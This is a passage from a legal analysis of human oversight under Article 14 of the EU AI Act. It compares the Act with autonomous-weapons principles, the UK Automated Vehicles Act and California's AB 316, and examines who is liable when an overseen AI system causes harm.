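The EU's data protection authorities tried to prevent this in the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), which treated a decision as solely automated if the reviewer routinely applied the computer's output without influencing the result. A reviewer had to have the authority and competence to change the decision. Article 26(2) of the AI Act now requires overseers to have much the same qualities.

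In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA gave only a general outline and said that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led a bank to refuse a loan.

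The Court of Justice held that calculating the score was an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. Otherwise there would be a gap in the applicant's protection, because SCHUFA could say it had decided nothing and the bank could not explain a score it had not produced. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it protects people who never think to object.

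The judgment places duties on the company that produced the score and knows how it works, even though a bank employee may have sent the refusal. This assigns responsibility in the opposite direction from a moral crumple zone. The judgment also helps with correction, because a person who can find out how a score came about has a better chance of showing it is wrong.

The Court did not define "strongly", and how often people agree with a system does not show how strongly they rely on it. At the benefits agency, a perfect caseworker would still confirm 90 per cent of the flags, and a careless one might confirm all of them. To tell them apart, a court would have to look at how they handled the wrong flags, or at least at whether they had the time and information to assess them. The case also concerned a score that one organisation passed to another, and the Court did not decide how much independent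 judgement a reviewer needs when the same organisation runs the software and makes the decision, as the benefits agency does.

In an earlier case, the Court treated human review more plainly as a means of correction. In 2022 it ruled on an EU directive under which the authorities screen air passengers' records for signs of terrorism and serious crime. In 2018 and 2019, individual reviews showed that at least five out of six people flagged by the automated screening were wrong matches. The Court required such a review by non-automated means and said its result must take precedence over the computer's. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) cites both cases as evidence that the Court regards human intervention as a source of fairness.

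### Oversight and accountability part ways, 2019 and 2020

The AI Act's direct predecessor was a set of ethics guidelines published in April 2019 by an expert group that the Commission had appointed. The guidelines set seven requirements for trustworthy AI. The first was human agency and oversight, and the seventh was accountability, which included audits, reports of harmful effects and redress for people harmed. The experts probably didn't see oversight mainly as a way to make somebody answerable, since they made accountability a separate requirement.

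The drafters said oversight was meant to keep an AI system from undermining human autonomy or causing other adverse effects, so they did not see it purely as correction either. Catching errors is part of preventing adverse effects, while protecting autonomy is closer to the 1990 idea that people should have a say in decisions about them.

The Commission kept this double purpose in its White Paper of February 2020, which set out options for regulating AI. The White Paper described four forms that oversight might take:

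- A person approves each result before it takes effect. The example was the rejection of an application for social security benefits.
- The result takes effect at once, but a person can review it afterwards, as with a refused credit card.
- Someone monitors the system while it runs and can intervene, for instance with a stop button in a driverless car.
- The designers limit in advance what the system may do, so that a driverless car stops operating when visibility is poor.

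The White Paper also proposed giving each duty to whoever was best placed to deal with the risk, so developers would handle risks from a system's design and deployers would handle risks that arise in use. The Commission said this did not settle who should be liable to people who suffered harm. It left that question to another law and discussed it in a separate report published the same day.

### What each version of the AI Act changed

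The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then each adopted a position before negotiating the final text.

| Text | What it did to the oversight rules |
|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | Made protecting health, safety and fundamental rights the stated aim. Placed the design duty on providers. Mentioned automation bias. Required two people to confirm a remote biometric match |
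| Council position, December 2022 | Required deployers to choose overseers with competence, training and authority. Allowed exceptions to the double check for law enforcement and border control |
| Parliament position, June 2023 | Added the environment to the stated aim. Asked for overseers with support, authority and knowledge of AI. Wanted oversight to allow a thorough investigation after an incident |
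| Final Act, 2024 | Returned to the 2021 aim. Left out the environment and the investigation. Kept the deployer's duty and added "support" |

The biggest change from the White Paper came in the first of these texts. Autonomy disappeared from the stated aim of oversight, as Corrêa and colleagues point out. So did the idea that a person must approve every refusal of benefits, and only remote biometric identification kept compulsory sign-off. (The final Act's preamble does mention autonomy when it recalls the 2019 guidelines in recital 27.)

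The memorandum that accompanied the 2021 proposal gives the clearest official explanation of oversight's purpose. It treats oversight as a means of prevention, grouping it with testing and risk management as ways to reduce wrong or biased decisions made with AI. If violations of fundamental rights happened anyway, people would get redress through transparency, traceability and later checks by the authorities.

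Recital 48 of the proposal suggested the same purpose. It called for overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority and, where appropriate, for systems that respond to the human operator and have built-in limits that the system itself cannot override. Such limits may help an operator stay in control, but they don't help identify who is to blame.

In the final Act this passage became recital 73, with an addition about helping overseers decide "if, when and how to intervene". Under the final recital, people should also be able to ensure that a system is used as intended and to deal with its effects over its whole lifetime. The standard in Article 14 became a little easier to meet. Overseers were expected to "fully understand" a system's capacities and limits in the 2021 text, but only to "properly understand" the relevant ones in the final text.

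Parliament's phrase about investigating incidents is the closest these versions of Article 14 come to assigning responsibility. An investigation may establish who was at fault, but it may also show engineers what to repair. The negotiators removed the phrase in closed negotiations. They may have rejected the idea or just thought that other articles covered it.

### The unexplained mention of automation bias

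The Commission's original draft of the AI Act already referred to automation bias in Article 14. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They searched the Act's legislative history for the reason it was included and found very little. The draft's recitals discussed bias only in general terms, and recital 73 of the final Act does not mention automation bias.

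The fullest explanation they found is in an opinion of the European Parliament. Parliament warned that people may come to trust AI more than their own judgement. It added that a human in the loop "as a corrective mechanism is not feasible in all cases", citing experiments. People who defer to a system also lose opportunities to practise their skills. Parliament proposed safer design together with "meaningful human oversight based on appropriate training".

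This is good evidence that oversight was meant to correct AI behaviour, since Parliament called the human overseer a corrective mechanism while doubting that it would always work. Automation bias would matter much less if the overseer were there only to take responsibility, because a caseworker who agrees with every flag can still explain herself to a committee or lose her job. The final wording, on the European Commission's page, singles out systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions, and people can act on these systems' errors without noticing them.

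The Commission's 1992 commentary expressed the same concern without the modern term, but it described deference as an official's failure to do his job. Article 14 treats deference as a predictable tendency that the provider must help overseers keep in mind. This moves part of the task of preventing it from the overseer to the provider.

Laux and Ruschemeier think the drafters brought the concept of automation bias into the law imperfectly. The bias occurs in the deployer's organisation, and its causes include motivation and working conditions as well as design, but only the provider has a duty to enable awareness of it. A software company can put a warning on a caseworker's screen, but it cannot lower her weekly quota. If legislators had followed the evidence on causes, they would probably have given the deployer a matching duty. This mismatch makes the rule less likely to work, but it is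 weak evidence that the drafters did not want it to work.

### How officials describe oversight now

In 2026 the Commission consulted on draft guidelines about which systems count as high-risk. Article 6(3) of the Act exempts some systems on the Annex III list, for instance those that do not materially influence the outcome of a decision. A company might try to qualify for the exemption by putting a person between the software and the outcome. According to Bauer, this does not qualify a system under the draft if the person cannot in fact overturn the output.

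Under that approach, the benefits agency could not have its fraud software classed as an ordinary office tool by hiring someone to sign the letters. The draft concerns classification, so it does not directly explain what Article 14 is for. But it shares with the 2017 data protection guidelines the principle that a person's involvement does not count unless they have real influence.

Technical standards may eventually give more detail. In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies to write standards for the Act's high-risk requirements, and Laux and Ruschemeier want these to refer to the latest research on automation bias. Corrêa and colleagues mention that the International Organization for Standardization is working on guidelines for human oversight throughout a system's life. Requiring providers to test whether overseers notice wrong outputs would put into practice the view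 that oversight is for correcting AI behaviour, while requiring only a training certificate and a signature would leave much more room for using it to assign responsibility.

### Wording, context and purpose

When the Court of Justice interprets EU law, it looks at a provision's wording, its context and the purpose of the law it belongs to. Recitals can help with this but cannot override an article. No court has yet applied this method to Article 14.

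The wording suggests that oversight was meant more for correcting AI behaviour than for assigning responsibility. Its stated aim in Article 14(2) is to reduce risks, and the abilities listed in Article 14(4) are those a person would need to do that.

The context mostly supports the same reading. Article 14 appears among requirements for the product itself, such as risk management, data quality and accuracy. The drafters used the words "accountability" and "responsibilities" where they wanted to settle who is responsible for what. Article 17 makes providers set up an "accountability framework" for their management and staff, and the heading of Article 25 refers to "responsibilities along the AI value chain". They used neither word in Article 14. The Commission also proposed a separate directive on liability for AI, which it later withdrew.

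Article 1 lists the aims of the AI Act as a whole. They include a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, a working internal market and support for innovation, but not compensation for victims.

The strongest argument that oversight was meant to assign responsibility comes from the rules on biometric identification. Article 12 requires the logs of these systems to identify the people who verified each match, and under recital 73 it may be enough to log their separate checks automatically. A record of names is an obvious tool for assigning blame, because if the police arrest the wrong person, it will help to show who confirmed the match. It could also help a supervisor to find a reviewer who needs more training.

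The lawyer could then cite the Commission's 2021 estimate that human oversight would cost the user of a high-risk system about €5,000 to €8,000 a year in staff time. If a caseworker costs the benefits agency €50,000 a year, that pays for five to eight weeks of her work. With 52,000 flags a year, she would have 14 to 23 seconds for each, which is too little time for anyone to correct fraud decisions. But the figure was a general one for different kinds of system, and the Commission said the cost would depend on the use. The estimate suggests that the drafters underestimated the work, not that they secretly wanted a scapegoat.

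Corrêa and colleagues make a more principled argument, treating accountability as one of three ways oversight can serve fairness, along with reducing errors and bringing empathy into decisions. Software can't be liable because it has no legal personality, but assigning a person to oversee it makes it easier to hold someone liable for an unfair result. They cite a similar idea from military policy, where Parliament has insisted on meaningful human control over AI-enabled weapons and such control helps to allocate responsibility for deaths.

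This explains why people might value oversight, but it explains less convincingly why the AI Act requires it. A claimant who has wrongly lost her benefits can already take action against the agency, which has legal personality and far more money than a caseworker, so she has a defendant even without an overseer. Corrêa and colleagues themselves say that accountability is not a focus of the Act, although the duties it assigns will inevitably affect who is accountable.

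The best case for using oversight to assign responsibility therefore relies more on the older law than on the AI Act. Official texts from 1975 and 1992 treated it as wrong for a person in authority to let a machine decide, regardless of how often the machine erred, and held that a person had to be responsible for the decision. But the same texts required real judgement, so they support assigning responsibility only to people with enough control to deserve it. None of the drafting documents from 1975 to 2024 contains a defence of holding a powerless operator responsible.

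The drafters left several gaps that matter for both readings. They never said how many errors an overseer should catch, or what should happen to one who misses them. They said almost nothing about a system that pursues the wrong goal. The closest they came was recital 73, whose built-in limits might stop such a system from taking certain actions but would not change its goal.

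## What do laws look like when responsibility is their stated aim?

Lawmakers can settle who answers for a machine with one sentence that names the responsible party or rules out an excuse. Governments did this for autonomous weapons in 2019, the UK Parliament for self-driving vehicles in 2024, and California for lawsuits about AI in 2025. Article 14 of the AI Act has no such sentence. This supports the view that the EU's drafters wanted oversight mainly to prevent harm, although the weapons rules show that one text can aim both to prevent harm and to assign responsibility.

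### Why the weapons principles insist on human responsibility

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a person intervening. Governments have discussed them for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms considered excessively injurious or indiscriminate. In a statement to the talks, Human Rights Watch (2016) warned of an "accountability gap". A court could presumably convict someone who deliberately used such a weapon to commit a war crime, but the organisation thought a weapon was more likely to do something unlawful that nobody expected. The operator, programmer and manufacturer would then all escape liability, and the machine itself could not be punished.

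Government experts at the talks drafted guiding principles in August 2019, and the treaty's members endorsed them that November, the Arms Control Association reported. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reproduces the wording. Under principle (b), people must keep responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons "since accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Under principle (d), states must also ensure accountability for developing, deploying and using new weapons, partly by operating them within a responsible human chain of command.

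Principle (b) keeps a person responsible because a machine cannot be held accountable, as the word "since" shows. That reason would apply equally to a weapon that never made a mistake. Article 14(2), by contrast, requires an overseer because she may reduce risks. Principle (b) also lists no abilities that the responsible person must have, so a commander who cannot call off an attack could satisfy its wording.

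The campaign group Article 36 (2019) saw some value in affirming that people remain accountable, but thought this was arguably too obvious to need saying. It also noticed that opponents of autonomous weapons repeatedly made the mistake of treating the weapons as if they had legal duties. For example, opponents would argue that a weapon could not apply the rule of proportionality, which forbids attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm. But the people who launch an attack are the ones who must apply that rule.

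Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, told the talks that meaningful responsibility is possible only if people have meaningful control over the weapon. If so, a law that aims at accountability must also give the responsible person some power to correct the weapon. Otherwise the law may only produce a "liability sponge", someone who takes the blame for harm they could not prevent.

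### The Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment"

The main US policy on these weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023). It requires a design that lets commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires rigorous testing of hardware and software, and training for the people who use the weapon.

This is a design duty, like the one in Article 14(1). The directive covers people's conduct in a separate sentence. According to the US Department of Defense's summary, anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon must take appropriate care and follow the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement. That sentence could help establish who was at fault after an unlawful attack. The sentence about judgment makes more sense as an attempt to improve decisions.

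However, judgment is a looser requirement than the abilities in Article 14(4). Suppose a commander studies an area and then launches a drone that will attack any enemy radar it finds there in the next hour. She has exercised judgment over the use of force even if she cannot call the drone back. An overseer under Article 14 would need some means of intervening or stopping it, as far as that was appropriate and proportionate. (The comparison is only about wording, because the AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes.)

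The phrase dates from the directive's 2012 version. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for missing the chance to clear up the phrase's ambiguity. CNAS (2023), a Washington security think tank, pointed out that the phrase had been central to the US position at the United Nations, so changing it would have been very significant.

### Control and accountability in the Geneva talks

By late 2025 the expert group was working on a much longer text that dealt with control and accountability separately. In part III of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December, the purpose of "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is to keep the use and effects of weapons within international law. Under the draft, states should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. They should also ensure that people can deactivate a weapon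 in time or that it can disable itself, and that it can't significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention.

Part V requires states to ensure that individuals are accountable and to have ways of investigating incidents that may have broken the law. Under the same part, states should provide understandable interfaces, instructions and training, both to "promote human responsibility and accountability" and to reduce the risk of unintended attacks. The AI Act requires much the same measures from providers and deployers, but in Article 14 its drafters gave only one reason for them, which was to reduce risk.

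The group revised this text until the last evening of its mandate. Before the final session, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) urged states in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) to keep the detailed measures on human control. The ICRC also wanted to ban autonomous weapons that target people, but the draft did not include such a ban.

The paragraphs on the human role were among the hardest to settle. On 3 September, the chair set them aside for informal talks that evening, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Negotiators also changed "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement". Greece preferred the old order but accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control, according to another United Nations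 transcript.

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. A United Nations transcript shows that earlier that day Türkiye stated for the record that the references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript from the following week, records Russia saying that human control is important for compliance with the law but that each state should choose what form the control takes. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced through last-minute changes and that the group had deleted important paragraphs.

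Part of the difficulty is probably that a rule about control limits which weapons an army can use. A state can agree that people remain accountable without giving up any weapon, so accountability language in a consensus text does not prove that its drafters cared most about accountability.

On 21 November 2026 the treaty's members met in Geneva to decide what to do with the report. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), they gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to write an international instrument, and postponed the decision on whether it will be binding. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. The treaty's consensus rule let them block a mandate for a binding text, although Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported such a text or were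 open to negotiating it.

### The strike on a school in Minab

The Geneva definition covers weapons that identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. It would not cover software that suggests targets for a person to approve. American forces used such software in the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026: Maven, a targeting system with AI features from the company Palantir. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, from November 2026, reports that Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

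One strike hit a school in Minab, Iran, and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, which Outlook India published in September.

Maven reportedly ran Claude, Anthropic's AI model, at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision. He also said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike.

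If a person approved the strike, principle (b) clearly applies, because someone is responsible for the decision. But that does not establish whether the person could have noticed the mistake. A thousand targets in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds, which does not show how long anyone spent on this target, since many people may have worked in parallel and planners may have studied some targets beforehand. The important questions are whether the person saw how old the intelligence was, received the warnings and had the authority to wait.

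The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so these questions remain open. It is also not publicly known whether the software proposed the school as a target or people had already chosen it from old records. Until those facts are known, Minab is not evidence that an operator is taking the blame for a machine, or that a human check failed because of automation bias.

### Immunity in the driving seat

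The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns responsibility much more precisely, and takes most of it away from the person nearest the controls. Under the Act, the government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving if it can travel autonomously, safely and legally. A vehicle travels autonomously only if equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to intervening immediately in the driving.

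While an authorised car drives itself, the person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge". She generally commits no offence through the way the car drives, for example if it speeds or runs a red light. Each authorised vehicle also has an "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer or software developer, which must make sure the vehicle continues to meet the self-driving test. Regulators can fine this company, order it to fix a problem or withdraw the authorisation. A company that withholds important safety information from them may commit a crime.

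The immunity covers only offences that arise from the driving, so the user must still have insurance and make sure that children wear seat belts. She must also be fit to drive, because the car may issue a "transition demand", the Act's term for a signal to take over. The car must give her a period of notice, and her immunity ends when that period does, even if she has ignored the demand. For vehicles with no user-in-charge, a licensed operator takes on duties such as dealing with breakdowns.

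The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, official bodies that recommend legal reforms, proposed this scheme in their 2022 joint report *Automated Vehicles*. They thought it unrealistic to expect someone who is not watching the road to deal with a burst tyre or a road closure unless the car has told her to take over. They also wanted a system for learning from failures, with regulatory sanctions for the company instead of prosecution of the person in the seat.

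These reasons address the problem that Elish calls the moral crumple zone. The Act removes most of that problem, but some of it could return at the handover. A transition demand, like an autopilot handing over with the required notice, moves responsibility to a person at a set time, possibly in the middle of a difficult situation. The British rules reduce this risk by requiring the car to cope safely if the person doesn't respond. How well they protect that person will depend on how much notice regulators require and how clear the demand is.

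The safety driver in Uber's fatal crash in Tempe would not have qualified for the immunity. Uber had put her there to watch the road and intervene, so her car would not have been travelling "autonomously" in the Act's sense. The Act frees people from responsibility only when the vehicle does not need them to supervise the driving. Article 14, by contrast, applies to systems that a person must be able to supervise.

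Much of the British scheme depends on further regulations. In June 2025 the government said it would allow pilot self-driving taxi and bus services from spring 2026 and aimed to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, no user-in-charge has yet been able to use the immunity, so nobody knows how prosecutors and courts will treat a disputed handover.

### California rules out an excuse

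California's Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316) is much shorter. It added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code and has applied since 1 January 2026. In a lawsuit alleging that AI harmed the plaintiff, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI may not argue in defence that it "autonomously caused the harm".

For example, a small firm lets an AI agent pay its bills, and the agent sends a client's money to a stranger. If the client sues, AB 316 prevents the firm from escaping liability by arguing that the agent acted on its own. The firm could still argue that it could not have foreseen the payment, that something else caused the loss or that the agent's developer was partly at fault.

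AB 316 prevents both the developer and the user from shifting the blame to a machine, which cannot pay damages. It does not make anyone automatically liable or specify which of the two is responsible. The client would still have to prove her case, for instance by showing that the firm was careless in giving the agent access to the account.

Its wording does not exempt individual employees either. A bookkeeper who supervised the agent might count as someone who "used" it, although a client would usually gain more by suing the firm. A rule like the British one, which names the responsible company and gives the individual immunity, would protect the bookkeeper better.

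AB 316's practical effect is hard to judge this early. Defendants have little reason to raise a defence that the statute plainly forbids, so the law may mainly affect settlements and the arguments lawyers decide not to make. Disputes are more likely over whether a defendant is claiming that the AI acted autonomously, which is forbidden, or that its behaviour was unforeseeable, which is permitted. A firm could describe the same payment in either of these ways, and if courts readily accept claims of unforeseeability, the law will change little.

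AB 316 requires no oversight. The firm can't use the excuse however many payments the bookkeeper checked, although her checks might help show that the firm was careful. Article 14 is almost the reverse, because it requires a means of supervision but does not determine which defences a company can raise in court.

### What the EU's drafters could have written

The EU's member states had joined the consensus on the 2019 weapons principles before the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021. The drafters could have copied the phrase about machines and accountability into Article 14, or added a sentence making the deployer answerable for whatever an overseer approved. They did neither, but they are unlikely to have forgotten the subject, because they were considering liability in separate documents at the time.

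The two later laws are weaker evidence of what the AI Act's drafters intended, because the Commission could not have considered and rejected either text. The UK Parliament passed its Act three years after the Commission's proposal, and California adopted AB 316 after the AI Act became law. Both still show that a legislature can assign responsibility openly.

All three examples also come from lawmakers who were willing to state their aim. A legislator who wanted an overseer to take the blame without having any real power would have good reason not to say so, and comparing the wording of laws would not reveal that motive. The main evidence against such a motive is that Articles 14 and 26(2) require the overseer to have real power over the system.

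The British Act also suggests a protection that the EU left out, which would shield an overseer from blame when her employer gave her too little time or authority to do the job. Without such a rule, a benefits caseworker who confirms a wrong flag after reading for a few seconds has to rely on employment law and national liability law for protection.

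## Who is legally answerable when an overseen system causes harm?

In the EU, the organisation that used an AI system, or the company that made it, usually has to compensate the people the system harms. The overseer rarely pays them directly, but she can still lose money or her job if her employer holds her responsible for a mistake. No EU rule on AI expressly protects her from that.

Take the claimant whose payments the benefits agency stopped after a caseworker confirmed a wrong fraud flag. Suppose she received €900 a month and the agency took three months to admit the error. By then she had lost her flat, spent €4,000 on moving and storage, and developed depression, which a doctor diagnosed. Suppose also that the AI Act's oversight duties already applied, although they will not apply before December 2027.

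The €2,700 in missed payments is easier to recover than her other losses, because she can appeal against the decision without proving that anyone was careless.

### Fines under the AI Act

A provider risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, if people cannot oversee its software effectively. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the two. The same limits apply to a deployer that breaches Article 26, for instance by assigning oversight to untrained caseworkers. Article 99, which sets these fines, does not list overseers. Regulators could fine an individual who is herself a deployer, such as a self-employed recruiter who uses hiring software, but not an employee merely because her employer made her the overseer.

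The agency may also avoid a fine, because each member state decides how far regulators can fine its public authorities. Even if the agency were fined, the claimant would receive none of the money. A Munich regional court, LG München I (2026), noted in a ruling against Google that the AI Act gives injured people only the right to complain to the regulator, in addition to any remedies they have under other laws.

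Regulators would also have to prove a breach. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so caseworkers' deference to the software could be used as evidence against the provider or the agency. One wrong confirmation would not be enough, because careful people make mistakes too. An expert witness might instead check how long caseworkers spent on each flag and what they had learned about automation bias.

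### Compensation under data protection law

The GDPR places its duties mainly on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. Laux and Ruschemeier consider it relatively clear that a deployer using an AI system is the controller. They would not normally count a company that only supplies the software as a joint controller, because it usually has no influence over the deployer's processing.

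Article 5(2) of the GDPR makes the controller accountable for following the regulation's principles, and Article 82 lets people claim compensation for financial and non-material damage. The claimant could seek the €4,000 and compensation for her distress. She would have to show that the agency broke the GDPR and that this caused her losses. A mistaken decision does not necessarily break the GDPR.

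Her case would be stronger if the caseworker had confirmed the flag by rote. The agency would then arguably have made a solely automated decision, which Article 22 forbids unless an exception applies. Laux and Ruschemeier add that a deployer can comply with Articles 14 and 26(2) of the AI Act and still breach Article 22.

If the agency blamed the caseworker instead, its defence would resemble one that the EU Court of Justice rejected in April 2024. A German company called juris had kept sending advertising to a lawyer who had objected to it, and suggested that an employee might have failed to follow instructions. The Court held that a controller cannot escape liability simply by pointing to a mistake by someone acting under its authority.

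### Where the caseworker can end up paying

The claimant could also sue for carelessness under national law. She would have to prove that someone failed to take reasonable care and that this caused her loss. Her lawyer would normally choose the agency as the defendant because it can afford to pay, and employers generally answer for mistakes that their employees make at work. Countries differ on what happens to the employee:

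- In Germany, the state is liable in place of a public official who breaches a duty to a member of the public. It can recover the money from the official only for intent or gross negligence.
- If a private German company employed the reviewer, the injured person could sue the reviewer personally. German labour courts then divide the loss between employee and employer. The employee typically bears nothing for slight negligence, a share for ordinary negligence, and most or all of the loss for gross negligence.
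- In France, since a ruling by the highest civil court in 2000, employees who stay within the task their employer gave them are not normally liable to outsiders.
- In England, employee and employer can both be liable. In 1957 the House of Lords let an employer recover damages from a lorry driver who had negligently run over a colleague. Insurers later agreed among themselves not to use this right except in cases of collusion or wilful misconduct.

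The caseworker is therefore most exposed after the claimant has received her money, when the employer seeks to recover it. In Germany, the dispute would be about whether the caseworker was grossly negligent. Confirming fifty flags a week without opening a file might count if she had 48 minutes for each. If she had five minutes, she could answer that the agency had breached its own duty under Article 26(2) to support her. (A private employer's promise to cover her share is also worth little if the employer is insolvent.)

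The agency could warn or dismiss the caseworker over a single flag, even if the claimant never sued. A labour court might find the dismissal unfair, especially if she had too little time or training, but she would have to bring the case herself, perhaps while out of work. Losing her job could easily cost her more than the claimant's €6,700 in financial losses.

Employers had these powers long before the AI Act, so Article 14 did not create the risk. But Article 14 may make blame easier to assign, because a document naming the caseworker as overseer is useful evidence of what she was supposed to do. Criminal liability is a separate risk, because prosecutors can charge an individual even when a company pays the compensation. The safety driver in Uber's Tempe crash, for example, was convicted.

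### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive to help people who could not prove how an AI system had harmed them. Claimants would still have had to establish the defendant's fault, but Article 4 would have helped them prove the causal link between that fault and the system's output.

A claimant could have argued that a provider breached the AI Act by designing a high-risk system that people could not oversee effectively. She would have had to prove both the breach and that the system's output caused her damage. If the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the output, the court would then have presumed that it did. Against a deployer, she could have relied on a failure to monitor the system as the instructions required, or to suspend it when appropriate.

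The defendant could have rebutted the presumption, or avoided it by showing that the claimant had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove the link herself. Under Article 3, courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and presumed a breach of duty if a company refused.

The proposal put the burden of oversight failures on organisations, but Recital 15 excluded cases where an AI system only supplied information or advice and a person then assessed it and acted. That exclusion would have mattered at the benefits agency. The Commission reasoned that claimants in such cases could trace the damage to a human act, so proving causation was no harder than in a case without AI.

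The agency's procedure might well have fallen into this gap, since payments stop only after a caseworker confirms the flag. If the software had stopped payments every Friday unless someone vetoed it, the presumption could have applied. An organisation might therefore have weakened a claimant's position by adding a compulsory sign-off. A court could have refused to count a click as a human "assessment" when the caseworker had not read the case, but the claimant would first have had to persuade it to do so.

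In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and it did so later that year. National courts can still treat a breach of an oversight duty as evidence of carelessness, but no EU rule requires them to presume that the breach influenced what the system did.

### Product liability after 9 December 2026

The EU's other liability reform, the new Product Liability Directive, became law. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that companies put on the market or into service after that date. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was negligent.

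Breaches of oversight duties could help her with the first of these. A court must presume that a product is defective if she shows that it broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the kind of harm she suffered. Article 14 looks like such a requirement, once it applies. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and she shows that it is at least likely.

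Under the directive, a manufacturer's liability to the injured person does not shrink when a third party, such as a careless overseer, contributes to the damage by an act or omission. If defective software and an inattentive caseworker together injured someone, the provider would owe that person full compensation. It could then try to recover part of the money from the agency, or possibly the caseworker, if national law allowed.

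However, the directive would do little for the benefits claimant. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data, with some exclusions for property and data used professionally. Her depression could qualify, but the stopped payments and moving costs would not, because purely financial loss does not trigger liability. Discrimination and breaches of privacy do not trigger it either. The directive will therefore matter more for medical devices and cars than for hiring, credit or benefits software. The agency is not liable under the directive for merely using the software, but it could be if it substantially modified it.

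A person harmed by an AI agent may be able to sue several companies. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that one company may provide the underlying model, another may provide the agent built on it, and a third may deploy the agent. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product, so the agent's provider might not be able to redirect an injured person's claim to the model's developer.

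The new directive makes Article 14 affect who pays, as the allocation reading predicts. But responsibility moves to the provider, whose breach does not increase the overseer's liability.

### Does the overseer become a liability sponge?

Melanie Fink, a legal scholar at Leiden, has warned that overseers may become liability sponges. According to Leiden University (2026), she cautions in her chapter on Article 14 against assuming that a human in the loop automatically makes decisions safer or fairer. There she judges the effectiveness of oversight by the overseer's authority, understanding of the system and working environment. Providers and deployers largely control all three, so an overseer could be blamed for weaknesses that only they could have fixed.

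Fink's warning applies more to workplace discipline than to compensation. EU data protection and product liability law direct claimants towards organisations, and suing a caseworker who has no money would recover little anyway. But an agency that has paid compensation may still dismiss the caseworker to show that it has dealt with the problem, because that is cheaper than hiring eighteen more.

Laux and Ruschemeier criticise a mismatch between who controls the causes of automation bias and who must make overseers aware of it. This mismatch could make it easier to blame the caseworker. In a dispute, the provider could point to the warning on the screen and the agency could point to its training certificates. If a regulator accepted both answers, the only remaining fault would be the caseworker's failure to pay attention. Laux and Ruschemeier would read Article 26(2) together with Article 14,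 so that deployers also had to enable awareness of the bias as far as they controlled its causes. This reading is plausible, but the text does not state this duty.

Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) argue in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* that a reviewer's approval does not transfer responsibility. In their example, a lender's AI agent proposes freezing customers' accounts, partly because it has guessed that the holders are women. A reviewer who handles 300 proposals a day, or one every 96 seconds in an eight-hour shift, approves the freezes. They argue that the lender must put oversight in place as a control and remains accountable under the GDPR. The approvals are evidence that the lender designed the oversight badly.

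The juris ruling supports them on compensation, but the reviewer may still be answerable in other ways. Their own scheme makes whoever adopts a recommendation answerable, together with whoever delegated the authority, for whether the decision involved real judgement. A reviewer who had an hour for each account and the power to refuse, but approved a freeze without reading it, could not blame the lender.

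In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, published in the digest of the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, the lawyer Nanda Min Htin argues that a regulator who requires people to do something they cannot reliably do is "effectively mandating a breach of duty". One of Htin's examples is a doctor who must verify an AI tool that finds tumours from patterns no human eye can see.

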